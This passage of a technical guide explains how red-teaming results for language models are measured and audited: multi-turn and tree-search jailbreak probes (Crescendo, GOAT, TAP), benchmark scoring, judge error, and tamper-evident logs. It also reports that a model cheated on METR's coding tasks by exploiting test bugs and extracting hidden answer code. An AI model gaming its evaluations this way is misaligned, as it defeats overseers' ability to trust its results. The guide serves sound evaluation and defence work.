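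To replay a successful attack, the tester needs the whole conversation, including the target's replies and the results of any tool calls. The last message may look harmless and work only because of what came before it. According to garak's documentation, another of its adaptive probes, the Generative Offensive Agent Tester (GOAT), keeps two histories. The target's history has only the messages and replies, which is enough for a replay. The attacker's history also includes its reasoning about what to try next, which helps a tester understand why the attack developed as it did.

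Running the attack again requires a record of the attacker model, its instructions, the turn limit and any judge that guided it. garak's maintainers advise using different models as attacker, target and judge, because a test may miss successful attacks if one model has several of these roles. In Red Hat's *Test model safety with automated risk assessment*, the settings for a scan built on garak specify both a judge and a model that generates test data, so a report that lists only the target would omit two of the models that shaped the result.

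The tester should also save abandoned messages, because when the target refuses, Crescendo can remove the refused message from the conversation and try another. The final conversation may then show five exchanges with no refusals, even though the attack needed twelve attempts.

A tester can replay a conversation in two ways, which can give different results. The first is to resend the attacker's messages and let the target answer each one afresh, but a later message may refer to something the target hasn't said this time. The second is to load the recorded conversation, including the target's old replies, and have the target generate only the last reply. This is easier to repeat, but if an updated target would now refuse at the second message, the replay skips that refusal. The test could then report a weakness that an attacker can no longer reach, unless the provider lets users supply the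 earlier replies themselves.

### Replaying an attack or searching again

garak includes both a search and a replay of the attack known as Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). TAP uses one language model to write variations on a prompt and another to judge them. It discards the variations that seem unlikely to work, sends the rest to the target and develops the most promising replies further. Under garak's default settings, each prompt branches into four, and the search can go ten levels deep.

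A live TAP search requires three models, including the target, and the judge has to be particularly capable. garak therefore also has a probe called `TAPCached`, which sends a stored list of prompts from an earlier TAP search. By default, the cached probe is on and the live search is off. If a default scan shows no successful attacks under TAP, the target has resisted the stored prompts, but the scan hasn't searched for new ones.

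Replaying a known attack tests whether it still works, while running a new search tests whether an attacker with a given method and budget can find an attack that works.

Suppose the bank's tester runs a live TAP search on 50 forbidden requests in January and finds a working prompt for 20 of them. The provider then updates the model. In June, the tester replays the 20 prompts and only two work, but a new search on the same 50 requests finds working prompts for 18. The update blocked most of the January prompts but did little to fix the underlying weakness. Replaying the old prompts alone would have made the fix look nearly complete.

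If an old prompt still works but the new search finds nothing, the target is still vulnerable, and the search probably failed by chance or used a weaker attacker.

The replay rate can fall even when the target hasn't changed. Testers save prompts that worked at least once, but those prompts may not work every time. If they typically work 40% of the time, sending each one again to an unchanged model will succeed for about 40% of them. The tester can measure this baseline by replaying each prompt several times soon after finding it, then compare later results with it.

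A team can compare two models by using the same forbidden requests for both, as HarmBench does, and giving the attack search the same budget against each. Replaying attacks found on the first model against the second would be unfair, because the search tailored them to the first.

### From a bug bounty to a reusable test

0DIN, Mozilla's AI security team, runs a *bug bounty* programme for attacks on AI systems, in which it pays outside researchers to report security flaws. Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* explains how the team turns its findings into tests.

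0DIN turns new attack techniques that researchers report for bounties into probes. Once a vulnerability is public, the team can add its probe to 0DIN's open-source scanner, and users can run it against their own systems. The scanner is built on garak and adds a graphical interface, scheduled scans and comparisons between models. It scores the bounty probes with a separate open-source library for measuring prohibited content.

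The first open-source release had 179 community probes covering 35 families of vulnerability, plus six from the bug bounty. According to Mozilla, each of the six represents a technique that had worked against AI systems in public use. That is better evidence than success in a laboratory, but it applies only to the systems the researchers tested, at the time they tested them.

Turning a finding into a test also means generalising from it. A bounty report may contain a single conversation with a single product, but garak's *Writing a Probe* treats about thirty varied prompts as a reasonable minimum, since a percentage based on one prompt means very little. Whoever writes the variations has to decide which features made the original attack work, and if they guess wrong, the prompts will miss the weakness.

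### Why published attacks lose value

Publishing a test lets more people use it, including the developer of the target model, who may train on it. Suppose 60 of a scanner's 200 public prompts work against a model. The developer uses all 200 in safety training, and only two work on the next scan. The attack success rate has fallen from 30% to 1%, but an attacker with a new technique may do as well as before.

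As developers fix the problems that a published set of attack prompts reveals, scores improve while less and less of the set represents the attacks that still matter. Derczynski and colleagues call this "dataset rot". It can happen without cheating, because prompts published on the web can end up in a model's training data by accident.

The same problem affected `atkgen`. The Anthropic conversations were public, and developers had used them to train models to behave better. They had probably trained many of the targets on the same conversations as the attacker, as examples of what to avoid. garak therefore saves the attacks that succeed in its own scans, so that testers can retrain the attacker on them.

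Filters can make a published test become outdated even faster. A provider can block a known prompt by recognising its wording, without changing the model. Testers can check for this by running the published prompts as written and again with a paraphrasing buff. If the originals fail and the paraphrases succeed, the provider has probably blocked the wording and left the weakness in place. If both fail, the fix covers at least some variations, though a different technique might still get through.

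Replaying attacks that worked in the past is an easy way to check whether an update has reintroduced a vulnerability that the developer had fixed. However, the results are a poor estimate of how the target would fare against someone looking for new vulnerabilities.

Attacks stay effective for longer when they're kept private. Mozilla offers a paid edition of the scanner with nearly 500 probes based on bounty findings that it hasn't yet disclosed. Customers get advance notice of new techniques, and developers have had less chance to train against them. But outsiders can't inspect a private probe or repeat its result, so they have to trust the company that wrote it. Private probes also become less secret with use, because running one against a hosted model sends its prompts to the model's provider.

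## How a result is scored

An attack success rate depends on the scorer as well as on the attack and the target. Two scorers can produce different rates from the same replies, and the difference can be larger than the difference between the models a tester wants to compare.

### Five kinds of scorer

The simplest scorer is *exact matching*, in which a program compares the output with a fixed piece of text. It works well when there is only one right answer, such as the flag in a capture-the-flag exercise, although it may reject "1,000" when the stored answer is "1000". A jailbreak has no single right answer, so researchers often look for refusals instead. The program searches each reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. This method wrongly counts a rambling, off-topic reply as a success and harmful instructions that begin with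 an apology as a failure.

A *final-state check* tests what the target has done to its environment. In the bank's test, this is the script that searches the fake mail server for a reset link sent to the outside address. Such checks catch only the outcomes their developers thought of. The bank's script could miss a link that the assistant had split across two emails. It would also record the attack as failed if the assistant tried to forward the link but got the address wrong. An agent that can access the checking code may be able to satisfy the check without doing the task.

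A *trained classifier* is a model that has learned from labelled examples to sort text into categories, such as harmful and harmless. It takes little compute to run, and a tester who keeps a copy can apply the same scorer a year later. However, it covers only the categories it was trained on. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's moderation classifier has no category for misinformation, so it can overlook a fake news article.

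A *judge* is a language model that marks outputs according to written instructions, and testers can change the criteria by rewriting the instructions. Its verdict may depend on things that shouldn't matter, such as the length or layout of a reply. A judge is also open to prompt injection, because the reply it reads may contain instructions on how to mark it.

*Human review* is the usual standard for checking the other four, but it is slow and expensive, and people disagree. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports human agreement on two sets of ordinary marking tasks. Cohen's kappa, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, was 0.92 on one set and 0.56 on the other. Reviewers' knowledge matters too. Wan and colleagues note that an annotator who can program can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim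 about the history of an unfamiliar country.

### HarmBench and the search for a standard

By 2023, researchers were publishing automated attacks quickly and measuring them in incompatible ways. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier work. They built the benchmark to hold the requests, the procedure and the scorer constant, so that only the attack and the target would vary.

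HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviours that an attack tries to get from the target model. Of these, 200 are plain requests, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with a background document and 110 come with an image. The attack generates prompts for each behaviour, the target replies to each prompt, and a classifier scores the replies. The target always picks its most probable next token, so in principle the same prompt always gets the same reply.

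The first comparison covered 18 attacks and 33 models and defences. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, but none of the attacks worked well against all the models. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones from the same family.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that the length set for the reply could change the attack success rate by up to 30% under refusal matching. A likely reason is that models sometimes start to comply and then refuse or add a warning. If the test cuts the reply off before that point, the program counts a success. Earlier papers had not standardised the length, so the researchers considered comparisons between them effectively meaningless. HarmBench sets the length at 512 tokens.

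For most behaviours, HarmBench's scorer is a version of Llama 2 that the researchers trained to reproduce GPT-4's verdicts. Copyright cases use a separate program that looks for the protected text. The Llama 2 scorer counts an attack as successful if the target clearly tried to do what the attacker wanted, even if the malware it wrote doesn't run. This separates a model's willingness from its skill. On a set of replies labelled by people, the scorer agreed with the human verdict 93% of the time, compared with 88% for a GPT-4 judge and 70% for refusal matching. The researchers also tested each scorer on random harmless paragraphs, which should all count as failed attacks, and refusal matching got only 28% of them right.

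Some attacks use a scorer to guide their search, and they may learn to fool the scorer instead of breaking the target. HarmBench therefore forbids attackers to optimise against its main classifier and supplies a second one, built on a different model, to use during the search. The main classifier made 41 errors on the labelled replies and the second made 51, with 26 in common. Mazeika and colleagues consider the two classifiers distinct enough, but an attack that exploits the shared errors could still receive a higher final score than it should.

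### Compliance or harm

Scorers disagree partly because they use different definitions of harm. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition, while 23 gave none. Most of the others adopted a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the scoring model.

The researchers then ran eight scorers on the same replies. To get the replies, they used two attacks with the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used dataset, on two small models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One attack was GCG, which searches for a string of text that makes a compliant answer more probable. One researcher labelled all 1,040 replies to GCG by hand and found that the attack had succeeded on 4.2% of the requests to Llama-2 and 5.0% of those to Llama-3. The eight scorers gave rates between 1.9% and 7.7%.

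Two of the scorers gave opposite results. Llama-3 looked safer than the older Llama-2 with the HarmBench classifier, which put the success rate at 1.9% for Llama-3 and 4.4% for Llama-2, but more vulnerable with OpenAI's moderation classifier, which put it at 7.7% and 3.5%. The HarmBench classifier missed 14 Llama-3 replies to requests for misinformation. The moderation classifier, which reads the reply without the request, flagged 32 apparent refusals, mostly of requests to make bombs or other weapons.

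Flagging a refusal is plainly an error, but some disagreements have no obvious right answer. When Llama-3 responded to a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, two scorers flagged it for violence and two others treated it as a parody. The model had done roughly what the attacker asked, but nobody was likely to believe the story. A tester has to decide whether success means compliance or a reply that could do harm. In their labels, Wan and colleagues counted steps for making a weapon as a success even if they wouldn't work, but counted fake news only if it could plausibly cause harm.

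A judge that marks on a scale also needs a cutoff. Wan and colleagues used one judge's marks from 1 to 5 and got a success rate of 4.6% when they counted marks of 3 and above as successes, but 1.3% when they counted only a 5. Shen and colleagues' multi-turn attacks succeeded at least 97.6% of the time under a lenient rule, but 66.7% to 78.6% of the time when the reply had to contain complete operational detail.

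Large differences are more likely to hold when the scorer changes. The second attack in Wan and colleagues' comparison alters the model itself to suppress refusals. It was more effective than GCG under all eight scorers, by 58 to 91 percentage points. The reversal between Llama-2 and Llama-3 involved gaps of only a few points, and the hand labels, which are one person's judgement, showed almost no difference between the two models.

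### How often judges are wrong

Scorers can agree on most replies and still be unreliable on the successful attacks. All eight of Wan and colleagues' scorers gave the same verdict on 928 of the 1,040 replies, nearly always that the attack had failed. But they were divided on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies hand-labelled as successful attacks.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) focuses on difficult cases like these. The researchers attacked four open models and kept only the replies that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. They then compared human labels for more than 6,000 of these replies with the verdicts of four other safety judges, including the HarmBench classifier. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did only slightly better than guessing.

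Over a whole test, a judge does better than a coin flip, because most replies in an attack test are refusals or other obvious failures, and the researchers' selection had removed most of these. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for its labels, describing 1,437 of 6,642 replies as harmful and calling this 78%, although it is 22%. The share of false alarms is therefore uncertain, but the finding should worry anyone who relies on a judge's positive verdicts without checking them.

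Adding more judges may not help. On several of the harmful behaviours in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong. Yang and colleagues found a similar limit when they studied general marking tasks rather than attacks. They asked a small model for its verdict several times and took the majority. Its accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Majority voting corrects independent errors, but the model's errors were almost entirely shared across votes.

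Stronger judges did better in Yang and colleagues' tests, but one of the best still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when they reversed the order of the two answers it was comparing. Order matters less in attack tests, where the judge usually scores one reply at a time. The program that reads the judge's verdict can also fail. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, the program recorded "A" whenever it couldn't read a first-round verdict, and it didn't log how often this happened.

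Testers can try out a judge before relying on it. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, that makes controlled changes to outputs. Some changes, such as extra blank lines or a paraphrase, should not affect the verdict, while others should reverse it. The tool can also load an Inspect log and edit an agent's transcript. When the researchers edited 16 transcripts to break the marking criteria, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 and the other three judges caught 14 each. The sample is too small to rank the judges, but it shows that they can miss a violation in a long transcript. In a test like the bank's, that would make the target look safer than it is.

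Judge error would do less harm to comparisons if it affected every model equally. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show what happens when it doesn't. Let α be the true attack success rate. The judge's *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts, and its *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The reported rate will then be, on average:

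TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In their example, attacks succeed 50% of the time on each of two models, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On model A, it counts 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones as successes, which gives a reported success rate of 46%. On model B, it counts 90% and 30%, which gives 60%. Model B looks more vulnerable because most of the judge's errors on it are false positives.

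Having people label a sample of each model's outputs helps, because it gives estimates of both rates. The tester can then rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate as (reported rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR), which gives 50% for both models in the example. Each attack also needs its own sample, because some attacks produce garbled replies that judges tend to misread as harmful.

### Success over many attempts

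An attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of working, and the attempts are independent, then the chance that all *k* of them fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance that at least one works is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With an attack success rate of *p* = 2%, an attacker who makes *k* = 100 independent attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

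Published comparisons sometimes mix success rates for different values of *k*. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that reported a success rate of 89% for an attack called Generation Exploitation and 31% for another called GCG. For Generation Exploitation, the study sampled 392 replies to each request, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one and checked whether it was harmful. For GCG, it sampled one reply. A request with a 1% chance of working on each attempt will work at least once in 392 attempts 98% of the time, so the comparison doesn't show that Generation Exploitation is the better attack.

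Chouldechova and colleagues also sent Llama 2 7B 160 supposedly harmful requests without a jailbreak. They sampled 50 replies to each at a high temperature and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. In an earlier study with the same requests, the best of 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% on this model. The two studies used different judges, and some of the requests were fairly innocent, but the result suggests that repeated sampling can achieve much of the success rate of a sophisticated attack.

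The formula can go badly wrong when a tester applies it to an average over cases that differ in difficulty. All three sets of cases below have an average success rate of 2% per attempt:

| Chance of success per attempt | Expected share of cases that succeed within 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| 2% in every case | 87% |
| 4% in half the cases, 0% in the rest | 49% |
| 100% in one case out of 50, 0% in the rest | 2% |

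The average success rate correctly predicts the share of cases that will succeed at least once in several attempts only if every case is equally difficult. Otherwise it overstates that share, because extra attempts don't help with cases that can't succeed, and further successes on the same case don't raise the share.

Chouldechova and colleagues saw the effect of this spread in an experiment with 49 replies per request. At most settings, the success rate for a single attempt stayed at about 20% as the temperature rose. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once increased, because more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none.

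A tester should therefore repeat each case and count how many cases succeed at least once within *k* attempts. But a few repetitions will often miss rare successes. A case with a 2% chance of success per attempt has an 82% chance of showing no success in ten attempts.

Attempts may not be independent. If the target always picks its most probable next token, as in HarmBench, sending the same prompt again adds almost no information. A provider may block an account after a few suspicious requests. But an attacker who learns from each reply may have a better chance on the tenth attempt than on the first.

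The judge's false positives also accumulate. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, then a model that never complies has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of appearing to comply at least once in 100 attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this problem in Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of each request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after correcting for false positives. The paper recommends counting an attack on a request as successful only after several replies have been flagged. Having a person confirm a flagged reply would also work.

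### What a low success rate can show

If every attack in a test fails, the true success rate may still be above zero. With a true rate of *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses this formula to work out which claims a test with no successful attacks supports.

If a model gives no harmful replies to 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its true rate of harmful replies is no higher than about 0.57%, or 1 in 174. A model with that rate would pass without a single failure 5% of the time, and a model with a higher rate would do so less often. A model that gives a harmful reply to one prompt in 1,000 would pass the same test 59% of the time. Reducing its chance of passing to 5% would take about 3,000 prompts, and about 30,000 for a rate of one in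 10,000. A benchmark of a few hundred prompts can therefore rule out common failures, but it provides little evidence about rare ones. If the bank's 100 planted emails all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%.

This calculation treats each prompt as independent. Benchmarks often contain many versions of the same prompt, which tend to succeed or fail together. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of each group of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation within it. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts give as much information as about 274 independent ones. Kaur also warns against counting each message in an adaptive attack as a separate trial. A red-teamer who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has carried out one trial.

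A failed attack is also weak evidence of safety if the attack was unlikely to work in the first place. Kaur suggests comparing how often an attack succeeds against unsafe models and acceptably safe ones. If a hypothetical attack breaks 90% of the unsafe models and 10% of the safe ones, it is nine times as likely to fail against a safe model as against an unsafe one. If it breaks 85% of the safe ones instead, it is only 1.5 times as likely to fail. To measure the success rate against unsafe models, testers need a model they know to be vulnerable. According to Kaur, laboratories often build such models but almost never report how well the attack worked on them.

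When a tester is estimating how often a target fails, results that include a confirmed failure can still support a lower failure rate. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model's rate of harmful replies is 1% or 0.5%, and finds one harmful reply in 520. This result favours the lower rate, because at 1% the tester would expect about five.

### When the target cheats

METR, a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI models, ran into a different scoring problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for ability rather than resistance to attack. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a person, not how long the model runs. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from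 a few minutes to a day.

METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of agent. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer. A scorer that checked only the final submission could have passed both attempts.

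METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

Each way of scoring cheating has a drawback. Counting it as failure may understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and the confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

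METR believes that the agent's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can also affect how much a model cheats, so another tester might see more or less cheating from the same model. For a security team, the cheating may be the most useful finding, because it shows that the model will sometimes break rules to reach a goal.

METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. It instead used the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to conclude that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models.

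## What the platform records

A platform combines the scores of individual test cases into the figure that people quote. Anyone who doubts that figure can trace it back to a case, and to what the target did in that case, only if the platform saved a record at every step.

### From a reported figure to one transcript

The bank's tester reports that 6% of the planted emails made the assistant forward the reset link. The test ran in Inspect, which writes a log for every task. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.log*, a reference page, lists the log's fields. An auditor could use them to trace the 6% as follows:

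1. Open the right log. The tester's report has to give the run's identifier or the log's file name, because the bank may have run the same test many times. The log's *status* shows whether the run finished.
2. Check what ran. The *specification* holds the task and its arguments, the dataset, the model, the scorer, the limits and the versions of the installed packages. It also holds the Git commit, which identifies a saved version of the code.
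3. Check how the assistant ran. The *plan* lists the solvers and their parameters, so the auditor can see whether the tester used Inspect's built-in agent or the bank's own.
4. Check the arithmetic. The *results* hold the 6% along with the numbers of scored and unscored cases. Six successes in 100 cases make 6%, but five in 83 would round to the same figure.
5. Find the successful attacks. Each *sample* has its own *score*, so the auditor can list the six cases that scored 1.
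6. Read the transcript of one of them. The sample's *messages* hold the conversation, and its *events* give a more detailed account of the model calls and tool calls. The events should include a call to `send_mail` with the outside address and the reset link among its arguments.

The commit identifies the code only if the tester had committed every change before starting, so Inspect also records whether there were uncommitted changes. If there were, the auditor knows that the code differed from the committed version but can't see how.

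Logged errors and token counts help explain a suspiciously good result. For each case, Inspect records the error or limit that stopped it, any errors that led to a retry, and the number of tokens used. If a case used a tenth of the usual tokens, the assistant may never have reached the planted email. A run marked "success" may still contain unfinished cases. When a tester recovers the log of a crashed run, one option treats those cases as stopped by the operator and lets the log count as complete.

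The most direct evidence of a leak is the fake mail server's list of sent messages. After the run, Inspect by default removes the sandbox along with the server, so the tester's code should copy the list into the log before then.

### Edited scores and changed settings

The scorer had counted seven successful attacks. The tester read the seven transcripts, decided that one of the forwarded links led to the bank's public help page, and changed that attack's score from 1 to 0.

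Inspect has a function for such corrections. In an example in the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files*, a reviewer changes a score and records their name and the reason, which is a bug in the model that graded the answers. Inspect adds the time, keeps the original score and every later edit in the score's history, adds an event to the transcript and recalculates the overall figure. The bank's auditor can therefore see that 6% was once 7%, find the edited case and read the assistant's message to check whether it contained the reset link, which would mean the correction was wrong.

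A tester can also mark a case as invalid, for example because the mail server crashed. Inspect stores the time, the author and an optional reason, and flags the whole log as containing invalidated samples. The function that reverses this takes no author or reason, so the log may not show who restored a case or why.

Settings can change while a test is running. The tester might start with a limit of 30 messages, notice that the assistant is running out of messages, and raise the limit to 60 after 40 cases have finished. The specification would still show 30, the value at launch. Inspect records the change in a separate list, with the new value, the time and the author, and records in each sample the limit that applied to it. The auditor needs the samples because neither limit applied to the whole run. Under the lower limit, used for the first 40 cases, many planted emails never reached the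 model, so the 6% combines results from two different tests.

### Gaps and errors in an honest log

Inspect keeps messages in its own format and converts them to the provider's format before sending them. To limit storage, by default it saves the raw request and reply only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. An agent resends the whole conversation with each call, so saving every raw request would take about four times as much space for a conversation twice as long.

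A few raw calls are enough to check that the conversion works at the start of a run, but not to settle a dispute about what the model received in its fortieth call. For a security test of 100 cases, the tester should probably turn on the option to save every call. Since early October 2026, Inspect has also logged the provider's identifiers for requests and replies, even where it doesn't save the raw text. A provider that keeps records could use those identifiers to look up a disputed call.

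A bug that the UK AI Security Institute fixed on 25 October 2026 shows why the raw text matters. According to the institute's *Changelog* (2026), the logged inputs and outputs of a model call could change if an agent later edited a message "in place", meaning that the agent's code altered the existing message in memory instead of making a new copy.

Agents have ordinary reasons to edit old messages. To save space, the bank's assistant might cut each email down to its subject line once the model has read it. With the bug, the log could then have shown the model receiving only the subject line of the planted email. An auditor might have concluded that the model forwarded the link without being told to, or that a failed attack had never reached the model.

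This required no tampering, and the altered transcript would have looked normal. An auditor can use the package versions in the specification to check whether a log comes from an affected release. Another release three days later fixed a fault that had let an agent's commands bypass the transcript.

Logs can also put their readers at risk. Before the release of 28 October, recalculating or editing a log could make Inspect load code files named in it, so a malicious log could have run code on an auditor's computer. Inspect now loads such files only if the reader states that they trust the log.

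### Snapshots and artifacts in Dioptra

Dioptra would store the 6% as a metric attached to a job. From that job, the auditor could look up the entrypoint and its parameter values, and then the artifact that holds the transcripts.

Dioptra links each artifact to a snapshot of the plugin that can read it. NIST's *Artifacts* explains that this lets the artifact be loaded even after the plugin changes. Inspect's log has only an identifier for the saved version of the code, so the auditor also needs access to the bank's code repository. If the bank deletes the repository, the auditor can't use the identifier to retrieve the code.

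However, the tester decides what a Dioptra transcript contains. If the `run_assistant` function returns only the assistant's final summaries, the artifact will contain no tool calls, and the auditor can't confirm any leaks.

A job normally creates its own artifacts, but a user can also create one by hand and attach it to an existing job, which is useful when the job failed to save a file. The artifact attributes that NIST lists include size and the times of creation and last modification, but no hash or signature that would reveal a substituted file. NIST also says that Dioptra currently has only one user group, so the bank can't yet use groups to separate the people who run tests from those who review them.

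### Why an edit history can't prevent tampering

The UK AI Security Institute describes Inspect's edit history as a "full audit trail". This is fair as long as people use the editing functions. But anyone with permission to write to the log file can change a score directly and save the result over the original, without adding to the history. The author's name recorded with an edit is no safeguard either, because the person making the edit supplies it.

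For logs stored in Amazon S3, Inspect has an optional check that blocks a save if the stored copy has changed since the editor loaded it. This stops two reviewers from accidentally overwriting each other's corrections, but a dishonest editor can leave the check off.

Several older techniques make tampering easier to detect:

- A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a formula computes from a file. Changing one character of the log changes the hash completely. If the tester prints the hash in the report, the auditor can later compute it again and compare. A hash stored beside the log adds little, because whoever changes the log can replace the hash as well.
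- A *hash chain* protects a record that grows one entry at a time. In the system that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, the hash of each entry covers the entry's number, its content and the previous entry's hash. Changing entry 41 therefore breaks the chain from that point on. Someone who controls the whole record can still recompute every later hash, and only a copy of the latest hash held elsewhere will expose them.
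- A *digital signature* shows that the holder of a particular secret key approved a particular file. It prevents outsiders from passing off their own version, but the tester who holds the key can sign a false log.
- *Write-once storage* keeps a file unchanged for a fixed period, even if its owner tries to replace or delete it.
- An *outside timestamp* is a signed statement from an independent service that a given hash existed at a given time. It stops the tester from writing a new log in June and presenting it as the one from January.

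*NovaFabric* (2026) applies these ideas to the records of AI agents. It signs the record of a whole session, adds a trusted timestamp, and appends the result to a *Merkle log*. This kind of log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the resulting hashes in pairs, and continues until a single hash covers everything. About 20 hashes are then enough to prove that an entry belongs to a log of a million, without showing the other entries. Web browsers already rely on public logs of this type, which make it hard to issue a fraudulent website certificate unnoticed.

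The bank could get much of the benefit from a simple script. As soon as a run ends, the script would compute the log's hash, send the hash for an outside timestamp and copy the log to write-once storage. Corrections would go into a new version, and the original would stay available. The script has to run automatically, because none of these techniques can detect a change that the tester made before the log was hashed.

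### Missing events and missing runs

An unaltered log can still be incomplete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) presents a tamper-evident recorder for agents but explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. The recorder protects the events it receives, but it can't guarantee that every event reaches it.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) recommends comparing the agent's log with a record that the agent doesn't write. In an invented case, a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. The firm has three records: the agent's log, a mail gateway's log of deliveries, and an authorisation server's log of the permissions people have granted. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window, which on its own would suggest that a person had approved the email. The gateway's log shows the delivery, but the authorisation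 server's log has no matching permission. If the server's log is complete for the period, this email disproves the firm's claim.

The bank's auditor can compare the transcript with the fake mail server in the same way. Every successful `send_mail` call should match a message on the server, and vice versa. A message without a call means the recording missed something or the assistant found another way to send mail.

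A tester can also leave out whole runs. If each planted email has a 6% chance of working, a tester who runs the test five times can expect the lowest of the five success rates to be a little over 3%. The tester could then submit only that run's log, with a valid hash, signature and timestamp. To prevent this, the auditor could require the tester to register each run before it starts and account for every registered run afterwards.

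Under Zhao's definition, an auditable claim must specify the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether it is true. "Our assistant resists prompt injection" specifies none of these. A much closer example is "In all runs of version 3 of this test in March, at most 6 of 100 planted emails succeeded", which also gives the auditor a reason to ask for all the logs from March.

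### Running the test in trusted hardware

The techniques described so far protect a log after the platform has written it, but they don't prove that the model named in the log produced the transcripts. A developer could test a safer model and log the results under the commercial model's name.

A *trusted execution environment* is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter what runs inside. In *attestation*, the hardware uses a key built into the chip to sign a hash of the software it has loaded. Someone elsewhere can check the signature to confirm which software is running.

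*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses hardware attestation to test a model that its developer won't release, with test questions that the auditor won't release. The developer and the auditor both check the attestation, encrypt their files and send them into the trusted environment, where the audit code runs. The hardware then signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions, and the environment publishes the statement in a public log. A customer can later ask for proof that the model answering their prompts has the same hash as the audited model.

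The prototype ran a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which use ordinary processors without graphics chips. The researchers had to *quantise* the model, which means storing its weights less precisely so that they take up less memory. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared the results with an unquantised copy on a graphics processor:

| | Trusted environment | Ordinary processor | Graphics processor |
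|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues say the trusted environment cost 21.7 times as much as a graphics processor, but in their table that figure matches the ordinary processor. The trusted environment cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. This is still only a few dollars, and speed is the bigger obstacle. If the bank's 100 cases needed 1,000 tokens each, the test would take about 15 hours in the trusted environment, compared with eight minutes on the graphics processor.

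Another problem is that the certificate applies to the quantised model, which scored 7.5 points lower on MMLU than the full model, although the researchers attribute part of the gap to a difference in context size. The developer can prove that the quantised model came from the full one, but the two may respond differently to an attack.

Newer hardware should reduce this overhead. Schnabl and colleagues estimated that graphics processors with built-in protection could bring it down to about five times, but noted in 2025 that such processors couldn't yet work together under protection, which ruled out the largest models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that encrypts the connections between several graphics processors and attests these processors along with the main processor. Companies have also begun to apply the method to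 hosted models. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft offers a service whose public policy specifies the approved versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions.

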